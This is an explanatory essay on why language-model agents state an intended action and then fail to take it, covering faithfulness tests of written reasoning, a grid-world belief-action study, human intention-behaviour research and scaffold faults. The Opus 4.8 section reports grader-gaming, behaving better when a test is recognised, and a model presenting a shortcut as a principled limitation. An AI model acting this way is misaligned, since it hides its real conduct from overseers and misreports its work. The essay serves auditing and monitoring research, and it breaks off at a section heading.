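The 13.2% figure for reasoning-action mismatch is easy to misread as the share of runs in which an agent fails to do what it concluded it should do. Jha and colleagues give it as a rate across the runs of their IT agents, but it also appears in the breakdown of MAST-Data, the dataset that Cemri and colleagues published with their taxonomy, and probably originated there. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with failures labelled by a language model.

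The figure appears to be a share of all the failures the model labelled, not of all runs. The rates for the six types of failure in its category add up to the category total of 32.3%. If they were shares of runs, the category total would normally be smaller than their sum, because a run with two types of failure would count only once towards the total.

The difference matters because the number of failures per run can vary. If 1,000 runs contained 500 labelled failures, 13.2% of those failures would be 66 mismatches, found in at most 6.6% of the runs. With 3,000 failures, it would be 396 mismatches, found in up to 39.6% of the runs. The share can also rise because developers have fixed other kinds of failure, even if agents contradict their reasoning just as often as before.

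The number also changes between versions of the dataset. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version, based on just over 200 runs, in which the whole category made up 36.94% of failures instead of 32.3%. *Maat* (2026), which presents a system for checking the work of several agents, leaves out the rates for individual types of failure because they differ between revisions. Since the 13.2% includes actions taken against the reasoning as well as actions left out, judgment-action gaps made up at most 13.2% of failures, if the labels are right.

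## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the action

Locating the failed step involves taking the agent's words at face value, but those words may have had little influence on what the agent did next. A coding agent that writes "I should run the tests before I hand this over" and then hands over untested code seems to have reached the right conclusion and failed to act on it. However, careful programmers write such sentences, and a model trained on their writing can produce one whether or not it is likely to run any tests.

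If the sentence was the agent's working conclusion, something went wrong between the conclusion and the action, and the auditor should look there for a cause, such as a long tool result or a scaffold that ended the turn. If the sentence had no influence, the agent was never going to run the tests because of it, and there is no interruption to find. This second case is also worse for people who monitor the agent, because its other statements of intent may be just as uninformative.

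An auditor can distinguish these cases by resampling, but not from a single run. Suppose the auditor reruns the agent 100 times from just after the sentence and another 100 times with the sentence deleted. If the agent runs the tests 70 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, the sentence matters a good deal, and the original run was among the 30% in which the agent skips the tests despite the sentence. If the counts are 70 and 68, the sentence makes little difference. The auditor also has to check how often the agent writes the deleted sentence again, because those reruns show little about what the agent does without it.

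Most published tests of faithfulness use questions with known answers, which are easy to score. These tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about why an agent skipped an action.

### Planting a hint

An early method was to add a cue to the prompt that sways the model, then check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice. In Young's more recent tests, the reasoning did not mention a hint that had changed the answer in 17% to 30% of cases.

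An auditor could adapt the method to agents, for example by adding a note to the task saying that the test suite takes an hour. If agents then skip the tests more often and never mention the hour, their written reasoning omits a cause of the skipping. If an agent does mention the hour, that is weaker evidence that the hour was the cause, since the agent might have skipped the tests for some other reason. The method also can't show whether the sentence "I should run the tests" had any effect. To test that, the auditor has to change the reasoning itself.

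### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They either cut a model's reasoning short and asked for the answer at once, which is also called forcing an early answer, or inserted a mistake into the reasoning before asking. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning they remove, the model probably did not need the text. If the answer changes to fit the mistake, the model was using the text.

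Edits can give misleading results. Suppose a worked solution ends with "so the total is 42", and a researcher changes a number in the second line but not the ending. A model asked for the answer may just copy the 42. The second line then looks irrelevant, even though the model may have needed it to reach 42.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that the model, when given a completed solution, relied mainly on the answer stated in the text. But when the researchers interrupted the model mid-reasoning, the answer was not yet available. Given only the question, the model was right 1.5% of the time. In a related test that revealed a correct solution one step at a time, fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were correct after the first step. An auditor who edits an agent's argument for running the tests should therefore also remove the sentence that states the conclusion.

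### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

Forcing a model to answer at many points in its reasoning shows when it settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*) made three open models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The models' confidence tended to jump instead of rising gradually. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest and usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

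The researchers call the sentence where this happens the commitment boundary. On average it came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end, but its position varied by model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

After the boundary, the models kept writing, often in the language of doubt and rechecking. To see whether this later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from a hard mathematics competition:

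| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. The table supports a weaker claim, because changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven. The researchers left the earlier text intact when they changed the later text, but when they changed the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have helped it recover.

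How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe on its activations, a forced early answer, and a second model that read only the text. On a broad set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the model was still writing as if it were undecided. The second model could not identify the answer from the text until later.

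On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went on. The difference in slope was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on easier questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the difference was 0.227 on the hard questions and 0.435 on the easy ones, so this model sometimes settled on an answer early even when the question was hard. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally identify the answer earlier in larger models.

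These two studies seem to disagree about phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". Scalena and colleagues often found such language after the answer had settled. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift. But that result compares whole responses, and when they checked whether the words and the shifts occurred at the same point, the results were inconsistent. An auditor therefore can't assume that a particular "let me reconsider" marks a real change of mind.

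An agent that settles on an action before it reasons could appear to have a judgment-action gap. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model with a confident first answer has little to gain from further reasoning and may discount any reasoning that contradicts it. Such an agent could write a sound argument for running the tests, then hand over the code without running them, as it was already going to do. The evidence for this in current agents is limited. The experiments mostly used models that weren't specially trained for extended reasoning. In the one reasoning model tested, the researchers had some success reading the final answer from the activations but little success changing it by editing them.

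When an agent runs the tests it promised to run, the result comes from outside its reasoning, unlike when a model rechecks its own arithmetic. That result can contradict what the agent had already concluded. A reader can also see in the log whether the agent ran the tests.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

In their October 2026 study of the belief-action gap, Okcu and colleagues applied several of these methods to an agent that acts. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a maze on a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received a text map of the whole maze and was told whether it held the key. It then reasoned and moved up, down, left or right. The study used 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

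The agent made each decision without a record of its earlier moves or reasoning, so the study can show how reasoning affects the next move, but not whether an agent forgets a commitment over many steps.

#### Calculating the gap

The researchers used probes to decode the agent's belief about where it was. They inferred how much it valued each position using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from the agent's choices to find values that would make those choices likely.

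The gap, R, is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the agent made. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B, and only two moves are possible:

| Move | Value if in A (80%) | Value if in B (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

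If the agent moves right, R is 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4. If it moves up, R is zero.

Across all decisions, the mean gap was about 40% smaller after reasoning than when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning. It also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, on the 762 decisions in situations absent from the probes' training data. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise.

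The loss of precision may explain part of the fall. If the probe in the example gave each cell a 50% chance, both moves would have an expected value of 2.5, so R would be zero whichever one the agent made. The estimate would be too vague to separate a good move from a bad one, and the zero would not mean that the agent had become more consistent. Something similar could have happened in the study, because the probe's best guess was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning but only 60.8% afterwards.

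The researchers' second measure, I, helps here. It is the value the agent could gain by learning its exact situation before choosing. In the original example, the agent would go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. That is 0.8 more than the best single move, so I is 0.8. In the study, I rose as R fell:

| Mean over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
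|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The rise in I cancelled about half of the fall in R. In situations new to the probes, the total fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. Judging by R alone may therefore greatly overstate the improvement from reasoning.

The values are also uncertain. The researchers fitted them separately for moves made before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not strictly on the same scale. On new positions, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. If the values barely predict what the agent does, a large gap may mean only that they estimate its preferences poorly.

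In a separate maze experiment, the agent's activations predicted the best move far better than they predicted the move the agent made (96.0% against 45.4%). This suggests that the activations contained useful information the agent did not always use. But the agent's moves were bound to be harder to predict, because it chose them with some randomness, while the best move follows a fixed rule.

#### When the choice settled

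To track how each choice formed, the researchers forced a move at up to 80 points in the reasoning behind each of 1,276 decisions. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before commitment, so choices formed more gradually than in the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues describe.

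In 753 of these decisions, the agent wrote an explicit conclusion in its reasoning. In all but one, its preference had settled before it wrote the conclusion, typically about 520 tokens (word fragments) earlier. The conclusion therefore usually recorded a choice the agent had already made. The earlier text may still have helped form that choice, because in 63% of decisions the agent mentioned a possible move before its preference settled.

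The model seldom changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the maze. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the model's answers became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases.

By the end of the reasoning, the forced move matched the agent's actual move in every decision. This fits Wang's results with labelled poker decisions, where the action also came immediately after the reasoning.

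#### Changing the text

The researchers next tested whether the reasoning could redirect the move. They paired the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The agent then gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the map's original move 13% to 16.5%. Adding an instruction to disregard the borrowed text changed the move in 5.8% of cases.

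The borrowed text clearly influenced the agent, but perhaps not through its arguments. In the agent's normal reasoning, 68% of the sentences before commitment described the maze. The borrowed text may therefore have misled the agent about its position, so that it chose a move that suited the position described in the text.

A second experiment needed only a short insertion. The researchers added a remark that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the agent's current second choice. They then forced a move at once. The effect depended on the probability that the agent had been giving to the move it originally made:

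| Probability before the insertion | Agent switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral remark that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the insertion mattered. The agent would have kept a settled choice if left alone, but one inserted sentence could often still change it.

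The test probably overstates how much such a sentence affects the agent in a normal run. The inserted remark named the answer and came right before the forced move, a problem that *The Last Word Often Wins* raises. If the agent had kept reasoning, it might have looked at the map again and rejected the suggestion.

#### Changing the activations

Edits to the model's activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations for the last 12 tokens before the forced move, which they could use to predict fairly well how decided the agent was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

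A probe can therefore find information at a place in the model where changing that information does not control the action. This is also reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' tool-use probes. But Okcu and colleagues tested only a few kinds of edit and had no edit known to work on this model for comparison, so their result does not show that the model ignored the information.

#### Three walls

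In the study's three most direct examples, the agent tried to walk into a wall that it correctly reported when asked separately. It had the information needed to avoid the mistake, although the question may have drawn its attention to the wall. The researchers picked these cases because they were failures, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

All of these results come from one fairly small model in a simple maze with a fixed layout. The decoded beliefs and inferred values are estimates, and may not match any belief or preference inside the model. The experiments with text are the most reliable part of the study because they don't depend on either estimate.

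### Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.8

In its May 2026 system card, Anthropic states that the written reasoning of Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, "is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". If this holds in ordinary agent work, auditors can treat an agent's written judgment as a good guide to what it will do.

The claim appears to rest mainly on an automated audit of about 2,600 simulated sessions. Other Claude models created the situations and scored the transcripts. One score, "unfaithful thinking", covers reasoning that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had seen only the model's output to the user. The rate of this reasoning fell by more than half between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

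This score measures whether the reasoning and the output agree, not whether one caused the other. The two will agree if a model follows a planted hint and invents a different justification, or if it settles on an answer at once and then writes an argument for it. A low score is still useful to an auditor because it suggests that open contradictions were uncommon in the simulated sessions.

A test that changes the model's situation and then examines its reasoning would give more evidence about causes. Anthropic ran a published set of such tests on recent Claude models, but the changes affected the models' behaviour too little for the results to be informative, so the company did not report them.

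Two other tests give some support. In one, Anthropic trained copies of the underlying base model on about 9,000 mathematics solutions, using either the original reasoning or a paraphrase of it. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that the exact wording did not contain hidden useful information. In the other, Opus 4.8 was poor at following instructions about what to include in or leave out of its reasoning, so it would probably struggle to conceal a consideration on purpose. Neither test rules out influences that never appear in the text.

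Anthropic's evidence suggests that such influences exist. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic also used an experimental method that translates activations into short descriptions. It found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because awareness of a grader is often harmless. When Anthropic counted only apparent attempts to exploit the grader, the rate was 0.5%, including episodes where the prompt mentioned grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, but warns that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor for this behaviour.

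The problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Another weakness is that both judges, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, came from the same developer as the model they scored. They generally agreed with each other, but related models may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges or with people.

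The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with that recognition and reran 200 of the simulated scenarios, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the most common pattern was that the model identified a relevant concern in its reasoning, but went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its response. Some of these cases would be judgment-action gaps, depending on whether the model had concluded that it should stop or warn the user.

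This shows that a model's reasoning and response can match less closely when something inside the model changes. It does not show that such gaps are common in normal use. The suppression also made the model's output worse in general, and suppressing unrelated activations increased misaligned behaviour too, though usually by less.

Even when an agent explains why it did not act, the auditor should not assume that the stated reason is the real one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the system card. The review mentions a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, although its activations suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut.

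## Why people fail to carry out their intentions

People also say they will do something and then don't do it. Psychologists have studied this for about fifty years, often by checking whether people who intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening do so. Their explanations suggest causes to look for when an agent skips an action, although some depend on things an agent may not have, such as appetite or tiredness.

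### Measuring the gap in people

A typical study asks people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week". Some time later, the researchers ask or observe what each person did. They then sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) pooled ten studies of exercise, covering 3,899 people:

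| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended to act** | 42% | 36% |
| **Did not intend to act** | 2% | 21% |

The gap, as Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues explain in *Beyond the cross‐section* (2025), is the share of intenders who did not act:

gap = 36 / (36 + 42) = 46%

Only 2 of the 23 people who did not intend to exercise (about 9%) exercised anyway. An intention to exercise is therefore nearly necessary but far from sufficient.

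Other estimates are similar. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) cites Sheeran's 2002 review, *Intention—Behavior Relations*, which found that across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not. A later analysis of exercise, with 25 samples and 29,600 people, found 47.6%. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, the share was just over a third, based on the students' own reports.

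Sheeran's review also combined ten earlier meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of many studies), which covered 422 studies and 82,107 people. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in what people did (0.53 squared), which psychologists consider a large effect. The correlation can be this high even if half of the people who intend to act fail to do so, because it also reflects the many people who did not intend to act and didn't.

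The more recent *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a lower figure, an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour across 465 studies. The correlation falls to 0.22 in the studies that took account of people's past behaviour, since someone who already runs every week is likely both to intend to run and to do it.

All of these figures count people who changed their minds for a good reason, such as a sprained ankle, among the intenders who did not act. Similarly, a Civilization agent that sensibly replans loses points in Andrews and colleagues' score. Intentions also change quickly. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 71% of the variation in exercise intentions came from day-to-day changes within the same people rather than differences between people. Jekauc and colleagues recommend asking about a particular occasion, close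 to the time. For example, a researcher could ask people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to attend Friday's fitness class, and then record who attends.

### What happens when intentions change

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments to test whether intentions cause behaviour or only correlate with it. In each experiment, researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, this raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36.

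The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.66 for intentions means that about 75% of the treated group had stronger intentions than the comparison group's average. For behaviour, d = 0.36 means that about 64% did better than the comparison group's average. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

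Even this may overstate the influence of intentions. Conner and Norman point out that another 15 experiments barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but changed behaviour more (d = 0.20), so some treatments must have worked in other ways, perhaps by raising people's confidence. In a separate analysis of 11 exercise experiments, intentions rose by 0.45 but behaviour changed by only 0.15. However, the experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, which is good evidence that intentions have some effect.

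### What gets in the way

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, sort the obstacles by when they arise. Many people never get started, and the simplest reason is that they forget. In one experiment, after only five seconds, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended. When they had to divide their attention, 24% forgot. Prestwich and colleagues describe another study of people who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but had not done so. Of these, 70% said that they forgot. Forgetting is an easy excuse, so the true share may be lower.

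People can remember an intention and still miss the chance to act on it, especially if the chance is brief or they have not decided what to do. Some actions also need preparation. For example, someone who intends to use a condom must first have one. Some people procrastinate until it is too late.

Competing goals interfere both before and after people start acting on an intention. Among people who failed to exercise as they had intended, 45% said they were too busy. The competing goal may be a temptation, and people sometimes justify giving in to it, for example by deciding that they have earned a break. Some researchers think people fail because they use up a limited supply of willpower, but the size and meaning of that effect are disputed.

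Some intentions are also weaker than others. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions were relatively stable over time and 0.27 for those whose intentions were less stable. People act more reliably on intentions that come from their own view of an action than on intentions that come from pressure from others, apparently because their own intentions last longer.

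Finally, people may ease off before they finish because they have made good progress, or they may persist with a plan that can no longer succeed.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a moment that the person will recognise. For example, someone with the goal "I want to exercise more" might make the plan "If I get home from work, then I will put on my running shoes." With only the goal, they would have to notice a good moment and then decide what to do, whereas the plan specifies the moment and the action in advance.

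Psychologists think such plans make the moment to act easier to notice and the action more automatic. In one experiment described by Prestwich and colleagues, half of the participants planned how they would collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half planned how they would spend it. The first group was quicker to recognise words connected with the room's location, such as "corridor", and 80% of them collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the second group.

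Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found that making a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65 on achieving goals. If the results follow a bell curve, about 74% of the people with a plan did better than the average person without one.

The effect looks smaller in a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer. *Implementation Intentions*, an online glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist, gives the average effect as 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour alone. At 0.27, about 61% of planners would do better than the average non-planner. Researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments than failures, which inflates such averages. One correction for this bias lowered the overall average only to 0.35, but another lowered it to 0.15.

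The type of plan also matters. Some studies under this label only asked people when, where and how they would act. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) note that the 2024 analysis found a larger effect, 0.43, for plans with a clear if-then form, but warn that these plans came disproportionately from laboratory studies in which the researchers supplied them. In their own analysis of 12 comparisons from everyday life, people with strict if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people without them.

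The effects of planning vary widely outside the laboratory. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women in which 92% of those who planned how to make an appointment attended cervical screening, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already highly motivated. In a study of 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania, telephone calls that asked people to plan their trip to the polls raised turnout only from 42.9% to 43.8%, partly because the callers did not reach many of the voters. A developer can build a similar trigger into an agent's scaffold, so that it would not depend on the agent remembering it.

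### Asking about an intention can change behaviour

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published an experiment in which some people predicted whether they would agree to volunteer three hours for a cancer charity. When a caller later asked for their help, about 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. It is usually much smaller: the average was d = 0.24 in one 2016 meta-analysis and d = 0.14 in another.

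Asking people what they intend to do may make them more likely to do it, so the gap between intention and behaviour could be wider among people whom nobody asks than among the people studied. Conner and Norman also describe studies of sports-centre use and cervical screening in which asking people whether they would regret not acting strengthened the link between their intentions and their behaviour.

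An auditor who questions an agent in the middle of a run faces a similar problem, as Cheng and colleagues' tool-use tests showed.

### Weakness of will

Philosophers have instead asked whether people who fail in this way act irrationally. Donald Davidson discusses akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, in the essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He defines it as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered.

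Acting against one's own judgment seems puzzling if people want most to do what they judge best, and do what they want most. Davidson answers that a judgment based on all the reasons someone has considered is still conditional on those reasons. A person can accept that the reasons favour getting up without reaching the unconditional judgment that getting up is better, which is the judgment that accompanies action. Such a person is irrational but does not hold two contradictory judgments.

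Richard Holton argues in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999) that when people call someone weak-willed, they usually mean that the person too readily gave up an intention formed to resist an expected temptation, rather than that the person acted against their better judgment. Holton later calls this kind of intention a resolution.

Suppose the alarm rings on Monday morning and Maya stays in bed instead of going for a run:

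- Maya had made no plan to run. She thinks that getting up would be better, all things considered, but stays in bed. She acts against her better judgment but abandons no resolution.
- Maya had resolved on Sunday to run, however comfortable the bed was. She now persuades herself, although nothing has changed, that a rest would do her more good. She acts on her current judgment, but she has abandoned her resolution too readily.

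If Maya had looked out and seen ice on the road, she could have dropped the run without either failure.

An agent resembles Maya in the first case if it writes "I should run the tests" and then hands over the code without running them. It resembles her in the second if it writes "I will run the tests" and later, having learned nothing new, writes "the tests are probably not worth running". An auditor would record the second case as a change of mind with a stated reason, not as a silent gap.

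The resemblance does not prove that the agent is akratic. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a related failure, holding a belief while judging that one's evidence does not justify it. A model might write that a function "can be exploited" and then, under a different prompt, that its analysis does not support this. The paper argues that these conflicting statements are not enough to show akrasia, because a model can assert something without believing it. A real judgment that the evidence is weak should also affect how the agent reports its conclusion and whether it asks for verification. A model that gives up its answer when a user objects is not akratic in this sense, since it no longer holds the original belief.

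### Which causes carry over to language models

Several of the human causes have a plausible counterpart in an agent's run that does not depend on what the agent feels:

| Cause in people | Possible counterpart in an agent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The commitment is hundreds of steps back, or the scaffold has removed it from the model's input | An auditor can check whether the model still received the exact words |
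| Missed opportunity | The turn ends or the run reaches its step limit before the action | The scaffold, not the agent, controls many of the opportunities |
| Competing goals | One instruction requires tests and another asks for a quick answer | Instructions can conflict without any competing desire |
| Unstable intention | The agent acts in only some reruns from the same point | Reruns can differ merely because the model chooses words partly at random |

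Temptation is harder to apply to an AI agent because it assumes a desire. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a model gave a morally wrong option an average probability of 0.44 when it had to act and 0.26 when it had to judge what to do. About two-thirds of this difference remained when the researchers removed the incentive to do wrong (0.28 and 0.16), so temptation seems to explain only part of it. The model deliberated before judging but acted immediately, which may explain much of the rest.

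Effort has no clear counterpart in AI agents either. A person may skip a run because they are tired, but models are not known to tire over a long session. A long session can still make an agent less reliable because the model has more text to process, and an agent may also have learned in training to keep its work short. Either could look like laziness without involving fatigue.

Holton's account also assumes that the person who makes a resolution is still there to keep or abandon it. An agent's commitment is a piece of text that the model receives again at each later step. A scaffold could switch to another model halfway through the task, and the new model would receive a promise it never made. A user who relied on the promise would still expect it to be kept, but if the new model broke it, nobody's will would have weakened.

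A more basic difference may be how much an intention influences behaviour. In experiments with people, strengthening an intention changes behaviour, though the behaviour changes less than the intention does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) ran a roughly comparable test on open models by changing the internal activations behind a judgment that an action should be blocked. This strongly affected the judgment, but it affected the model's preference for acting less than 11% as much as changing the activations tied to the action did. A judgment is not quite an intention, and the test edited activations rather than giving the model new arguments. Still, an auditor cannot assume that an agent's "I should" influences its behaviour as much as a person's intention does.

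About 54% of people who intend to exercise do so, and the Civilization agents scored 57.7% overall for keeping their commitments. The similarity between these figures isn't meaningful, because one counts people and the other counts commitments.

### Whether to describe agents in human terms

The main argument for using the human vocabulary is that it suggests causes an auditor can test. If an agent may have "forgotten" a commitment, the auditor can repeat the commitment just before the action is due and see whether the agent then acts more often. In human research, strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour only modestly, so telling an agent more firmly that tests are important may achieve less than prompting it at the right moment. The philosophical distinction between acting against a judgment and abandoning a resolution is useful even if an agent has no will, because the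 two leave different evidence in a transcript.

The argument against describing AI agents in these human terms is that they can make a guess sound like an explanation. "The agent forgot" seems to identify the cause, but the scaffold may have deleted the commitment, or the model may have received it and done something else. "The agent was tempted" is worse because it implies a desire that nobody has shown. Words such as "lazy" and "weak-willed" also assign blame, which could lead an auditor to call a missing action misalignment before ruling out a capability failure.

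The human terms are therefore more useful for suggesting what to check than for reporting what was found. A developer can tell what to fix from "The scaffold removed the commitment 40 steps before the tests were due", but not from "the agent forgot to run the tests".

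## Causes of missing actions in language-model agents

An agent may write "I should run the tests before I hand this over" and then hand over untested code for several different reasons. It may have written the test command in a format that the surrounding software could not read. The sentence may no longer have been in the agent's input, or it may have been there and the agent still produced something else.

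It is sensible to start with the causes an auditor can check by reading records. Software faults come first because they can look like any of the other causes, and a developer can fix them without changing the model. Causes inside the model come last because confirming them takes many reruns. Okcu and colleagues caution that even their measurements of a model's internal activations do not identify the cause of an individual failure. To test a suspected cause, an auditor therefore needs to change one thing and count how often the agent then acts.

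### Faults outside the model

A model makes a tool call by writing text in a special format. The serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, converts this text into a structured call. Different families of models use different formats. If the software is set up for the wrong one, or the model leaves out a bracket, the call stays in the message as ordinary text. The scaffold then finds no call, treats the message as a final answer and ends the turn, and the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried to act.

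A parser can fail to extract a tool call that the model wrote, as Liu and colleagues saw with DeepSeek-R1. This leaves a fragment in the model's message, such as a tool's name followed by its inputs in braces. The auditor should look for the fragment in the raw output, because a scaffold may strip it before saving the transcript. The auditor can confirm the fault without a rerun by applying a corrected parser to the same output. If it extracts the missing call, the model made the call and the original parser missed it.

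A limit on output length can also cause a missing action if the model reaches it before writing the tool call. The response's status then usually shows that the model reached the limit.

Software can also log an action that the model never chose. In the button-pressing experiments by Schmied and colleagues, a program searched each response for "ACTION=" followed by the name of a button. If it found no valid button, it pressed one at random. The models often caused a random press on their first step by writing "ACTION=random". Random presses made up at most 3.2% of steps, too few to distort the results. But someone who saw only the log would have taken them for the model's choices.

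In other runs the call is missing from the raw output too, and the run ends right after the announcement, as it did with GPT-4.1's promise about the M drive. The scaffold may have ended the turn before the model could make the call in its next message.

To test whether the scaffold ended the run when the agent had only paused, the auditor can restore the run at the point where it stopped, send a neutral message such as "continue", and count how often the agent makes the promised call. The message should not mention the action, because a reminder might also help an agent that had dropped it. If the agent acts in 45 of 50 reruns, the scaffold probably caused the failure. If it moves on to something else, the cause lies in the agent rather than the scaffold. The Cursor user who had to ask three or more times before the agent edited any files may have had this second problem.

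### Loss of the commitment over a long run

During a long run, an agent's transcript may outgrow the model's context window. The scaffold then deletes the oldest text or replaces it with a summary, and a commitment such as "I'll test this once the refactoring is finished" can easily disappear. An auditor can check whether the commitment was still present by reading the exact input the model received when the action was due. The saved transcript is not enough, because it may contain text that the scaffold had already removed from the model's input.

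Some scaffolds discard commitments by design. The button-pressing models received a list of their past presses and rewards but, like Okcu and colleagues' maze agent, no record of their earlier reasoning.

If the commitment is still in the input, hundreds of later tool results may have weakened its influence on what the agent does. Oota and colleagues found that agents seldom followed long plans, which fits this explanation, but the agents may instead have replanned.

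An experiment by Schmied and colleagues shows that a model can repeat an action because its history contains many repetitions of it. They gave models a short record of random button presses, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. They counted a model as copying only if it chose the repeated button when the record contained a better one. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, copied in 96% of cases, and its confidence in the repeated button rose with the number of repetitions. Gemma 2 27B copied in only 14%. A coding agent that has made a hundred file edits might similarly make another edit after saying it would run the tests. This is a conjecture, and the 27B result suggests that larger models are less prone to such copying.

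An auditor can check whether a long history caused the missing action by shortening the history between the commitment and the deadline while leaving the commitment unchanged. If the agent runs the tests in 30 of 100 reruns with the full history and 80 of 100 with most of the intervening steps removed, the long history was probably the cause. The auditor should remove only steps that don't affect whether the tests are needed. Repeating the commitment just before the action is due is a weaker check, because the repetition also works as a new instruction, which could help whatever the cause was.

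### Habits from training

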